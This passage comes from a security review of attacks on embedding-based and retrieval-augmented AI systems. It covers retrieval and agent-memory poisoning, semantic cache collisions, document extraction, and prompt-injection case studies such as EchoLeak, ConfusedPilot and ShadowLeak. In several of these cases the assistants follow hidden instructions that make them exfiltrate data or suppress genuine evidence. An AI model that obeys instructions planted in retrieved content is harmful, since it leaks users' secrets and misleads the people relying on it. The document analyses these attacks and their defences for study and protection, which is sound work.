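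For voices, *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) reports up to 91.65 per cent success within 50 queries, with no recording of the victim and no stolen template. The attack requires a system that returns the similarity score as well as accepting or rejecting. If x is a known vector and t is the template, both of length 1, their cosine similarity is x · t, which gives one linear equation in the template's unknown numbers. With 192 unknowns, 192 independent queries would determine the template, and fewer can give a good approximation if voices vary mainly in a few directions. The paper identifies turning the template back into audible speech as the main obstacle for earlier attacks, and presents a model trained specifically for that step. An operator can withhold the scores by returning only yes or no, though an attacker may still learn something from many such answers.

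An older experiment, *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023), assumed an attacker with full access to the recognition model, as when an app installs it on users' phones. The attack synthesised speech for individual people in the model's training data, so the leak came from the model rather than a database of templates.

### Liveness checks and template protection

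A thief with a rebuilt face still has to get it into the login system. The 2017 study describes two routes: showing the camera a fake, such as a printed picture or a mask, or injecting the image directly into the recognition software. To detect fakes, liveness checks look for depth, movement or skin texture, or ask the user to turn their head. A voice system can ask for a random phrase, which defeats a replayed recording but not necessarily a program that can speak any sentence in the victim's voice. Injection bypasses the camera, so the operator also has to verify that the image came from a genuine camera on an untampered device. None of these checks prevents a thief from using a rebuilt face to identify the template's owner.

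Template protection aims to make the stolen record itself less useful. In a simple version, the system multiplies each person's template by a secret rotation R before storing it, and does the same to every new embedding. Rotation preserves angles,

(R t) · (R x) = t · x

so the login works as before. After a theft, the operator can choose a new rotation and enrol the person again, and the old record no longer matches. This is only as strong as the secrecy of R. A thief who steals R along with the template can reverse the rotation. If the operator uses one R for everybody, an attacker with enough pairs of original and rotated templates can solve for it, much as ALGEN solves for its matrix. Designers have proposed more elaborate schemes. *SlerpFace* (2024), for example, uses spherical linear interpolation, which moves a vector along the arc towards another one.

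Without template protection, a stolen face template cannot be reset like a password. The victim can enrol with a new photo, but a good recognition model is trained to give photos of the same person nearly the same vector. An image rebuilt from the old template may therefore still pass, even at a bank or an airport that never lost any data. Once somebody has recovered the face, template protection cannot undo this.

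The laboratory results show what a thief could do with a template, but not whether anyone has used one to log in to a real organisation. For many employees, a thief could more easily use photos from the company website and recordings of talks. Stolen templates are most useful for targeting people who have kept their faces and voices offline, and for processing thousands of people at once.

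## Experiments on planting documents in a search system and probing its contents

The attacks described so far read information out of stored numbers. An attacker who can add a document to a search system can also change what it returns to other people. An attacker with only a chat window may still be able to find out what the system holds.

### Two conditions for a planted document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The search has to return it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the language model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition).

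For a search that returns the k closest chunks, the retrieval condition is

cos(q, p) > s_k(q)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the planted document's vector, and s_k(q) is the similarity between the question and the kth-best genuine chunk. If the five best genuine chunks score 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75, a planted document needs to score only just above 0.75 to reach the top five. Adding genuine documents to the store makes this harder only if they raise s_k(q), so a million extra documents about gardening do not make it harder to plant one about pensions.

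Zou and colleagues showed that planted texts work reliably only if they both match the question well enough to be retrieved and support the false answer. They planted five texts per question among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and the search returned five results. Texts that merely repeated the question filled all five results, but the language model gave the false answer only 3 per cent of the time. Texts that contained only the false claim filled about half the results and produced the false answer 69 per cent of the time. Texts designed to do both filled 96 per cent of the results and produced the false answer 97 per cent of the time.

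Other experiments focus on retrieval. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) presents GASLITE, an attack that tunes a passage's wording against a known embedding model. The Black-Hole Attack, by Li and colleagues, inserts vectors directly into the empty regions near cluster centres, where they become hubs.

| Attack and target | What the attacker knows | Planted items | Size of store | Result |
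|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one question | The question, but not the embedding model | 5 texts per question | 2.7–8.8 million | False answer to 91–99% of questions |
| GASLITE, one question | The question and the embedding model | 1 passage | 8.8 million | First place for every question |
| GASLITE, one subject | The embedding model and sample questions on the subject | 10 passages | 8.8 million | In the top ten for over half of new questions, on six of nine models |
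| GASLITE, any question | The embedding model and 25,000 sample questions | 100 passages | 8.8 million | In the top ten for 5–20% of new questions, on most models |
| Black-Hole, any question | All the stored vectors | 1% of the store, or about 27,000–88,000 vectors | 2.7–8.8 million | In the top ten for 46–94% of questions |

Only the PoisonedRAG row measures wrong answers. In the other rows, an attack counts as a success if one planted item is among ten results, although the language model might not use it.

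### Attacks on one question

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers. Without an attack, the language model answered 70 to 83 per cent of them correctly, depending on the collection. The attack still worked on 94 to 100 per cent of questions when the researchers enlarged the store to 21 million Wikipedia passages. These results come from older language models, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

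The search returned five passages, so five planted texts could push out all the genuine evidence. The attack succeeded less often when the search returned more passages than the attacker had planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

PoisonedRAG is better evidence that language models base their answers on retrieved text, even when it is false, than that embeddings themselves are vulnerable. Attackers who knew the embedding model and tuned their texts against it succeeded 90 to 97 per cent of the time, no more often than attackers who did not know it. A keyword search would probably return such texts too.

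GASLITE depends much more on the embedding model. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted toxic statements that never reached the top ten on their own. When they added the question's words to the statements, between 31 and 96 per cent reached the top ten, depending on the embedding model. After tuning with GASLITE, every statement ranked first. Tuning text to exploit the embedding model therefore helps an attacker a lot when the content is irrelevant to the question, but may be unnecessary for a plausible lie on the right subject.

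### Attacks on many questions

An attacker rarely knows exactly what someone will ask. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore aim each planted passage at the average of a group of question vectors. Suppose there are n questions with vectors of length 1, and every pair has similarity c. A passage that points in the direction of their average has the same similarity to each question:

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For 100 questions on one subject, with c = 0.6, this is 0.78, compared with only 0.33 for 100 questions on unrelated subjects, with c = 0.1. If genuine passages score about 0.7, the planted passage ranks above them in the first case and scores far below them in the second. This is why ten passages can cover much of a subject, while a hundred cover only a small part of everything people might ask.

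In a simulated product search, ten tuned passages for an invented phone brand put the brand in the top ten for 76 per cent of new questions about buying a phone. The iPhone was in the top ten for 75 per cent, with about 115,000 passages that mentioned it or its maker. Ten untuned copies of the same advertisement never appeared.

Results varied widely between embedding models. One popular research model, Contriever, was so vulnerable that a single passage reached the top ten for every question on a subject. Contriever compares vectors by their dot product, which increases with a vector's length as well as with how closely its direction matches the question's, and the attack exploited this by producing unusually long vectors. Among models that use cosine similarity, which ignores length, those that give even unrelated texts fairly similar vectors tended to be easier to attack.

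A planted passage can reach the top results without changing the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif also added ten passages, tuned on a different collection, to the Harry Potter books in an open-source chat application. At least one passage reached the top three results for 65 per cent of 20 questions, but only 35 per cent of the answers became negative about the character. The application split the books in its own way, which altered many of the planted passages, so the attack does not require them to stay intact.

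The Black-Hole Attack needs no sample questions. Li and colleagues planted vectors equal in number to 1 per cent of a collection of 5.2 million passages, and these filled 68 to 77 per cent of all places in the top-ten search results, depending on the embedding model. They describe the number of planted vectors as small, but it was about 52,000. With a tenth as many, the share for the most vulnerable model fell from 77 to 41 per cent.

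Reading the stored vectors helps an attacker but is not essential. An attacker who could read only a tenth of them still filled 19 to 62 per cent of the places. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not read the store but knew its embedding model, and who computed cluster centres from public collections of questions. This attacker filled more than 30 per cent of the places in 10 of 14 collections. The method sometimes worked better than using the stored vectors, because questions tend to lie in a different region from documents. It failed in the four collections where the two regions nearly coincided.

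The effect on answers was serious but smaller than one might expect from the top-ten figures. In a complete RAG system, the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones (measured by F1) fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on one set of questions and from 23.2 to 7.5 on another.

### Public test collections and private document stores

These experiments mostly use Wikipedia or web passages and questions with one correct answer. A company's store is usually smaller, but size alone does not determine how easy it is to attack. A planted document about annual leave may have to compete with several high-scoring versions of the leave policy, while one that answers a question no genuine document covers has little competition.

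The test systems also let every user search every document, whereas in Microsoft's SharePoint pipeline a planted file reaches only people with permission to open it. An intruder with an ordinary account would need to plant the file somewhere widely shared, such as the staff wiki, to influence the answers the finance director receives. Some systems rerank their results with a second model before passing them to the language model. Li and colleagues found planted items still got through for more than 80 per cent of questions at the largest reranking depth they tried.

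The attacks in PoisonedRAG and GASLITE need no access to the search system beyond the ability to add text, which outsiders often have when the system collects public web pages. PoisonedRAG cites an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. GASLITE also needs the embedding model's weights, which anyone can download for an open model but not for a commercial one such as text-embedding-3-small.

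The Black-Hole Attack is harder to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the vectors themselves. The ingestion program computes vectors from the text of uploaded files, so uploading a file doesn't give an attacker that choice. Someone with a key that allows writing directly to the database can choose the vectors, but may also be able to overwrite or delete genuine records. More plausibly, an attacker could publish a dataset with its vectors already computed, and an organisation could download it. When Li and colleagues poisoned three such datasets, the planted vectors filled 71 to 76 per cent of the places in the top ten search results.

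### Filters, agreement and provenance

One common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. It caught the original GASLITE passages, which contained strings of unrelated words. Ben-Tov and Sharif then rewarded fluency during tuning, and the new passages passed the filter while the attack kept most of its success. The filter did little against PoisonedRAG, even though that attack had not been adapted to evade it. A language model had written PoisonedRAG's false claims, so catching most of them also meant discarding many genuine texts.

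A filter for unusually long vectors did better. An adapted version of GASLITE evaded it, but its planted documents reached the top ten results for only 9.6 per cent of questions. The filter is relevant only to systems that compare vectors using the dot product.

When Zou and colleagues reworded each question before the search, the attack's success rate fell from 97 to 87 per cent on one collection, from 99 to 93 on another and from 91 to 79 on the third. Rewording is therefore a weak defence, and an attacker does not need to predict a user's exact words. Removing duplicate texts had no effect, because the planted texts all differed. Two RAG designs that assess whether retrieved passages are relevant or useful still gave the attacker's answer for 70 to 87 per cent of questions.

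Li and colleagues tested defences that look for hubs or try to remove them. The table gives ranges across three collections for an attack with no adaptation. Recall is the share of correct search results that the system still finds.

| Defence | Planted share of the top ten | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53–77% | – |
| Rescaling similarities or vectors by their mean and spread (Z-score normalisation) | 65–83% | 86–90% |
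| Subtracting the average vector and restoring unit length | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| Spreading the vectors out to remove hubs (noHub) | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| Removing vectors that turn up in too many test searches | 2–7% | 95–96% |

The last defence is weaker than it looks because its test searches use vectors from the store, so an attacker who aims at the region where questions lie can avoid them. Against that attack, the defence cut the planted share only from 93 to 92 per cent on one collection and from 81 to 68 per cent on another. SeCon-RAG, a filter that flags vectors close to cluster centres, had the same weakness. It caught 98.3 per cent of planted vectors when the attacker had used the store's own clusters, but only 13.5 per cent when the attacker had used public questions.

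Another defence is to compare the retrieved documents with one another. A simple vote among them helps only if most are genuine, and Zou and colleagues found that the attack usually succeeded when most were planted. TrustRAG treats close agreement as a warning sign, so it splits the top ten documents into two groups and discards the more tightly packed one. This flagged 74 per cent of the planted vectors in the main Black-Hole Attack. But planted vectors had filled nearly eight of the ten places, so about two remained alongside one to three genuine documents.

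Provenance checks examine where a document came from. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can invent a plausible source, though they did not test this. Their objection applies to what a document states about its own origin, but not to a log in which the ingestion program records which account added each file. Such a log would not stop an intruder using a colleague's account, but would let the operator exclude untrusted contributors and delete everything that account had added.

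The vectors planted in the Black-Hole Attack also do not match their text. Recomputing every vector with a new embedding model removes the planted ones. Li and colleagues call the cost prohibitive, yet they estimate it at about $166 for 138 million passages with text-embedding-3-small, which many organisations could afford. Organisations could also recompute a sample with the existing model and look for mismatches.

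### Poisoned memory in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. Many agents keep a long-term memory of earlier sessions and search it before starting a new task. If a malicious email states that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address, an agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the statement as a preference might leak every later invoice too.

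The memory adds a condition, because the agent has to save the planted content before it can retrieve it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore measures writing, retrieval and use separately. The chance that the whole attack works is

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

If an attack's three successive steps have chances of 95, 50 and 70 per cent, for example, the whole attack works 33 per cent of the time. Reporting only the last figure would make it look about twice as effective. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about an experiment that measures later use only in cases where writing to memory succeeded.

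The same survey reports that an attack called AgentPoison succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time after poisoning under 0.1 per cent of the records, but the attacker could write to the store directly. Another attack, MINJA, needs only ordinary conversation with the agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that MINJA's developers claim over 95 per cent success at writing to memory and over 70 per cent success overall on most datasets, but objects that they mainly used idealised or controlled settings. According to *MemPoison* (2026), earlier attacks that simply join a trigger phrase to a malicious instruction fail against many agents, because these agents save only what seems important and split unrelated statements into separate memories. The paper's own attack is designed to survive that selection.

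*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source memory systems on 155 task sequences of 3 to 60 sessions each. The attacker's only action is to add text once to something the agent reads, such as an email. All five systems were vulnerable, though to very different degrees, and refining the text for a particular system raised attack success by about 2 to 31 per cent. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may also record what it did, creating another poisoned memory that would remain if the original were deleted.

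The five systems store memories in different ways, including linked notes and graphs of people and things, so vector search cannot be the whole explanation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories more readily helps agents with long tasks but exposes them to more attacks. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. Content filters have trouble detecting MINJA because its messages look harmless and its reasoning looks plausible.

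### Collisions in a semantic cache

A semantic cache saves money by reusing answers. It stores each question's vector with the answer, and returns that answer to anyone whose new question satisfies

cos(u, q) ≥ τ

where u is the old question's vector, q is the new one's and τ is a threshold. If customers share the cache, an attacker can ask a question that produces a harmful answer and whose vector lies close to that of a question someone else is likely to ask. The next person to ask it gets the harmful answer directly, with no language model to weigh it against other evidence.

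Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, compare embedding-based caching with hashing. Unlike a secure hash, an embedding keeps similar inputs close together, which makes the cache useful but also lets an attacker engineer a match. They tried to match 50 ordinary questions without access to the cache's embedding model or similarity threshold, and used a public model to tune their own questions. With up to 1,000 search steps per question, the strongest version of their attack produced a match for 87 per cent of the targets on GPTCache, an open-source cache, 81 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock service and 88 per cent on Microsoft's Azure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, confirmed cache poisoning on all three major public clouds.

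This attack exploits the representation itself, so the attacker doesn't need permission to add documents. But the attacker has to anticipate the victim's question and act before it is asked, and the two must share a cache. As with KV caches, giving each user a separate cache stops the attack but loses much of the saving from caching.

Salting, a defence that needs fewer resources, adds the same secret text to every question before embedding it. In the 50-question experiment, it reduced the match rate by at most 21 percentage points. But in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), salting blocked all of about 800 such collisions. They set each defence to reject 5 per cent of legitimate matches, and at that setting a stricter similarity threshold alone blocked 95.5 per cent of the collisions. Tuned collisions may therefore be fairly easy to stop if the operator accepts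 losing some legitimate matches.

Naturally worded questions are harder to stop. The table shows the share of poisoned entries that each defence blocked at the 5 per cent setting. *LaCache* (2026) reports a near-zero attack rate against one form of poisoning. Its defence compares the stored answer with the start of a fresh one, so it can miss a false answer with similar wording.

| Defence | Tuned collisions | Questions with an added false answer | Naturally worded questions |
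|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
| Salting | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% |
| LaCache | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% |
| Deletion test | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% |

The deletion test is Zhang and Yao's proposal. A poisoned question usually combines a rewording of the victim's question with extra content that produces the false answer. The test deletes parts of the stored question and calculates

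gain = max cos(u′, q) − cos(u, q)

where u′ is the vector of a shortened version. If the stored question scores 0.93 against the new one and a shortened version scores 0.98, the gain is 0.05, which is suspicious. Removing part of an honest paraphrase usually lowers the score. A harmless addition such as "please answer briefly" also produces a gain, so a further check looks for signs that the deleted words affected the stored answer.

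The test takes about 0.02 milliseconds per match, while the language-model judge takes 4.4 seconds. Attackers who knew how the test worked got more entries past it. One adaptive attack reduced the share blocked to 33 per cent, but few of the entries that got through still produced the false answer. That attack succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent without a defence. The strongest adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the victim's question, succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time, down from 59 per cent.

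Semantic caches can also fail without an attacker. In a replay of about 64,000 real chatbot prompts with a similarity threshold of 0.90, 84 per cent of the matches were between prompts that needed different answers.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

A person with only a chat window may want to know whether a system holds a particular document. A company might suspect that a rival has obtained its draft contract, or a stranger might want to confirm that a clinic holds someone's file. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test for an attacker who already has a copy of the document. Each query contains a short summary, so that the search will find the document if it is there, and a question that the system can answer accurately only by using the document. Correct answers suggest that the document is in the store.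 The queries read like ordinary requests, so a filter for suspicious prompts has little to detect.

A test for whether a document is in the store can miss one that is present or report one that is absent. False alarms matter more when few of the documents checked are in the store. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 documents, of which 10 are present, with a test that detects 90 per cent of those present and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the rest. The test gives 9 correct reports and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its positive results are correct.

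Asking several questions about each document makes the test more reliable. If the system answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time with the document and 30 per cent without it, requiring eight correct answers out of ten detects 93 per cent of the documents present and wrongly reports 0.16 per cent of absent documents as present. This assumes that the answers are independent, but a later draft of the same contract could supply all ten answers and make an absent document appear to be present.

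An operator can weaken the test by declining to answer questions about single documents, but honest users ask such questions too. Permission checks are a better defence where they are possible. If the search ignores documents that the user is not allowed to open, those documents cannot affect the answer.

### Extracting stored passages

In extraction, the attacker goes further and tries to make the assistant repeat the passages it has retrieved. The number of chunks each search returns limits how fast this can go. If each question brings back five chunks, copying a store of 100,000 takes at least 20,000 questions. In practice it takes far more, because many searches return the same chunks, as in the HypRAG experiment on uneven search results. An attacker interested in only one subject, such as redundancies, needs far fewer questions.

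The copies may also contain errors. A language model can shorten a passage, merge two or invent a missing detail, and the attacker has no original to compare with the result. If differently phrased questions return the same wording, it is less likely to be invented, but checking this takes more queries.

Limiting how many questions a user can ask slows bulk copying but does little to protect a single sensitive passage. If the model is told not to quote its sources, the text is still in its context, and a user might persuade the model to reveal it. If the search applies the user's own up-to-date permissions, a chat user can extract only what they could already open. Extraction is then mainly a risk for public assistants that draw on private documents, and for organisations where an intruder is using an employee's account.

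## Attack demonstrations on commercial AI assistants

Since 2024, several teams have made assistants from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Slack leak data or give false answers. Unlike researchers who attack their own laboratory systems, these teams usually had to guess how the search worked and get past filters they could not inspect. A successful demonstration shows that an attack worked when the researchers tried it, but not how often anyone else has used it. Most of these demonstrations come from firms that sell protection against such attacks and have little reason to publish failed attempts.

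### EchoLeak: an outside email in an internal search

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files, internal sites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can query it, but anyone can send them an email, which Copilot can then search. Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, used this to build an attack it called EchoLeak. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the firm's own account.

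The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions hidden in ordinary business prose. When the employee later asks Copilot about a subject the email appears to cover, the search fetches the email along with internal documents, and the language model follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential data. The employee's browser automatically requests the image, sending the data to the attacker's server.

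The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or click a link. They do, however, have to use Copilot (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

Several protections failed. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions passed the email, and a filter that removes outside links from answers missed one way of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The attacker also worded the email so that Copilot would not cite it, which left the employee with no sign that an outside message had influenced the answer. The failures of the link filter and the approved list are ordinary web-security errors.

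According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat so far and any files or messages the search had fetched. The amount of sensitive information at risk therefore depended on the employee's question. A question about a planned acquisition could expose more than one about parental leave, because the search might fetch the draft terms.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything, but Ravia believes no setting could have protected them before the fix. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added an option to keep outside messages out of some Copilot searches and began removing certain links and images from incoming content. These measures restrict how instructions get in and data gets out, but do not stop the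 model from following instructions it finds in a document.

The flaw was open for at least four months. Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks and that no customers were affected. Because it runs the service, Microsoft is best placed to know, but outsiders cannot check its account.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure how serious an attack could be, so they do not show how many attacks took place or whether EchoLeak caused harm.

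Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary with the same title as Ravia's, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". The general weakness was old by 2025, but Aim Labs added a way to exploit it without a click and without knowing in advance what the employee would ask.

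### Making the email likely to turn up

An email about one subject rarely matches whatever an employee asks. Aim Labs got round this by covering many subjects at once, which it calls RAG spraying. Ravia explains this in terms of embeddings, assuming for simplicity that Copilot uses a vector database, which "might or might not be the case". A short email is a single point in the latent space and lies close to only a few questions. A long email is split into many chunks, and if these cover different workplace subjects, their vectors spread out and lie close to many more questions.

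Planting more chunks quickly improves the attacker's odds, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose one chunk turns up for 2 per cent of an employee's questions. Over ten independent questions, it has an 18 per cent chance of turning up at least once. Twenty chunks that each match a different 2 per cent would together cover 40 per cent of questions, and the chance of at least one turning up over ten questions would be above 99 per cent.

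Aim Labs also considered a method that depends more directly on the embedding model, in which an attacker would scatter altered copies of the same instructions across the latent space. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, randomly changing a text's characters lowered its cosine similarity to the original to as little as 0.7, less than the similarity between two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. Ravia expects a language model to understand the altered text anyway. But choosing good copies requires knowing the embedding model, and Aim Labs did not know which one Copilot used. Garra and colleagues later showed how to identify a hidden model from a search system's behaviour, provided the attacker has access to that model.

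Aim Labs wrote the email about common workplace subjects. Ravia reports that this was enough for Copilot to retrieve it for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. A keyword search would probably have found the email too, since it used the same words as employees. So although EchoLeak depended on retrieval, it is not good evidence of a weakness in embeddings.

### ConfusedPilot: a false report from a colleague

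*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated an attack on the same product a year earlier, in which the attacker is a dishonest employee. In its example, a sales manager's report at an invented company shows rising sales of fleece jackets. A saleswoman shares a fake report showing falling sales, hoping the sales director will close the region.

The fake report alone failed because Copilot presented both versions with links to both documents, which would have made the director suspicious and exposed the saleswoman. When she added a sentence giving her report priority over all others, Copilot presented only her version. Other added sentences made Copilot leave out the source or refuse to answer questions about the sales.

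In the laboratory attack PoisonedRAG, planted texts could push the genuine evidence out of the search results. In the Copilot attack, the search found both reports when the attempt failed, and presumably also when it succeeded. The attack succeeded because the model followed an instruction to ignore one of the reports. RoyChowdhury and colleagues believe that Copilot searches by embedding, but the attack does not depend on this.

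With 100 to 500 genuine documents on the subject, the answer took between 74 seconds and almost seven minutes to change after the fake report appeared. Deleted documents still influenced answers because Copilot searches an index that it updates only periodically. It kept using a deleted fake report for about 42 seconds and a deleted genuine one for about 164 seconds. The same delay could expose a confidential file that someone had shared by mistake and quickly withdrawn. This is an ordinary synchronisation problem, like the one in Microsoft's SharePoint pipeline.

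RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured these delays but not how often the attacks succeeded. In their printed examples, Copilot's answers combine the genuine report's revenue figures with the fake report's falling percentages. Either the model mixed the two reports or the paper contains an error.

According to the paper, the model receives documents and instructions as one piece of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Banning it from following anything in a document would also stop it from using a legitimate guide to writing sales summaries. The project's web page, *ConfusedPilot*, mainly blames poor access control and data security, which explains the sales example less well because a company may have good reason to let its sales staff share reports.

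One of the researchers, Mohit Tiwari, is chief executive of Symmetry Systems, a data-security company. Microsoft contacted the team after it presented the work at the DEF CON hacker conference, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

### Slack AI in 2024

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a similar attack from August 2024. Slack AI answers questions using a company's Slack messages, including everything in public channels and any private messages the user can read. In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key, which programs use like a password, in a private channel. The attacker had an account in the same workspace and posted instructions in a public channel with no other members.

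When the developer asked for the key, Slack AI retrieved both messages. It answered with a false error message and a link that would send the key to the attacker if the developer clicked it. The answer cited only the developer's own channel, and the attacker's post did not appear on the first page of search results.

The permission check worked as Slack had designed it. The developer was entitled to read both messages, and the attacker never gained access to the private channel. But the check controlled only who could read a message, so an untrusted writer's text could still affect an answer that contained someone else's secrets.

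Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was "intended behavior". SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch a day after PromptArmor published its findings. Slack AI had begun searching uploaded files on 14 August. PromptArmor thought this might let an outsider attack by hiding instructions in a PDF that an employee then uploaded, but had not tested this.

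### Disclosures since EchoLeak

Noma Security found a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise in June 2025 and named it GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes how attackers could put instructions in an ordinary document, email or calendar entry. A routine search on a related subject then brought the instructions into the assistant's context, and a request for an image carried data out. Google fixed the flaw by November. It changed how its systems retrieve and index content, and separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, its platform for building search tools. Noma told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders cannot judge how well the fix protects against other attacks.

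ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and read a connected Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the web request came from the agent's servers, so monitoring on the company's own computers could miss it. The researchers reported success in every controlled test, which is strong evidence that the attack was reliable in their set-up. However, a real inbox may contain more competing material, and its owner may never ask the agent for a suitable search.

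*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, describes further attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, including data theft and persistence through its memory feature. Microsoft has patched the flaws under CVE-2026-24299.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) disclosed a flaw in Copilot's Enterprise Search that an attacker could exploit without planting a document. The attacker's instructions were in a link to a genuine Microsoft address. If an employee clicked it, Copilot treated part of the address as a request and searched the employee's data with the employee's permissions. The demonstration extracted the title of an email, which can contain a login code. Varonis argues that the same method could reach files on salaries or acquisitions.

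Two ordinary web flaws completed the attack. Copilot's filter made images harmless only after Copilot had finished writing its answer, but the browser had already requested them by then. The browser's list of approved sites also included Microsoft's Bing, which would fetch an outside address on request. EchoLeak had used Microsoft Teams in the same way, so fixing that route in 2025 had not removed this type of error.

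Microsoft patched SearchLeak, tracked as CVE-2026-42824. The company called the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

### CodeWall's test of McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal assistant called Lilli that searches more than 100,000 documents. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, broke into Lilli from the internet. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found 22 endpoints (addresses through which programs use the system) that required no login. One of them had an SQL injection flaw, which allowed text sent by a user to run as a database command. According to CodeWall, the agent had full read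 and write access to the production database within two hours.

The company lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts among the exposed data. It also lists 3.68 million document chunks, with their storage paths and file metadata, and more than 266,000 vector stores held with OpenAI. If all the chunks came from Lilli's roughly 100,000 documents, each document would average about 37 chunks, which is plausible for long reports.

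McKinsey had earlier told The Stack, a technology news site, that it used OpenAI's embedding models to turn all its knowledge into vector stores. But CodeWall does not report stealing or decoding any vectors. If the chunks were readable, as CodeWall claims, an intruder would have had no reason to steal or decode the vectors. CodeWall also does not make clear whether the agent could open the OpenAI vector stores or had only found records of them.

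The write access may have been more dangerous than the exposed chunks, because the same database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that control how it answers. Someone who changed them could have influenced answers throughout the firm without planting a document or getting it to rank highly in a search. CodeWall reports that the agent could have changed the prompts, but does not report that it did so.

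McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and reports that the company fixed it "within hours". An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not confirm CodeWall's figures or address access to employee data or McKinsey's own research, so it does not directly contradict most of CodeWall's account.

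McKinsey and CodeWall seem to disagree about whether the files were at risk. McKinsey said they were stored separately and never at risk, according to ig.technology, a small news site. CodeWall describes direct download links that would work for anyone who knew where to find them.

*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, finds the vulnerability credible but the scale unproven. It objects that CodeWall published no screenshots or other technical proof, and did not distinguish between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. A single database query could return a count of 3.68 million chunks without anyone reading them. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the blog post before publication, which makes outright invention less likely but does not mean that McKinsey endorsed the numbers.

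### Embeddings, instructions and ordinary errors

| Case | Part played by the search | Did the model follow planted instructions? | Ordinary software or permission problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Retrieved an outside email; broad subject coverage helped | Yes | Link filter and approved list let data out |
| ConfusedPilot | Retrieved a colleague's fake report | Yes | Index was slow to remove deleted files |
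| Slack AI | Combined a public post with a private message | Yes | Answer could contain an outside link |
| GeminiJack | Retrieved a planted document | Yes | Image request let data out |
| ShadowLeak | Agent read a planted email | Yes | Agent could send data to an outside address |
| SearchLeak | Found the victim's data, but no planted document | Yes, from a link | Late filtering and a Bing service let data out |
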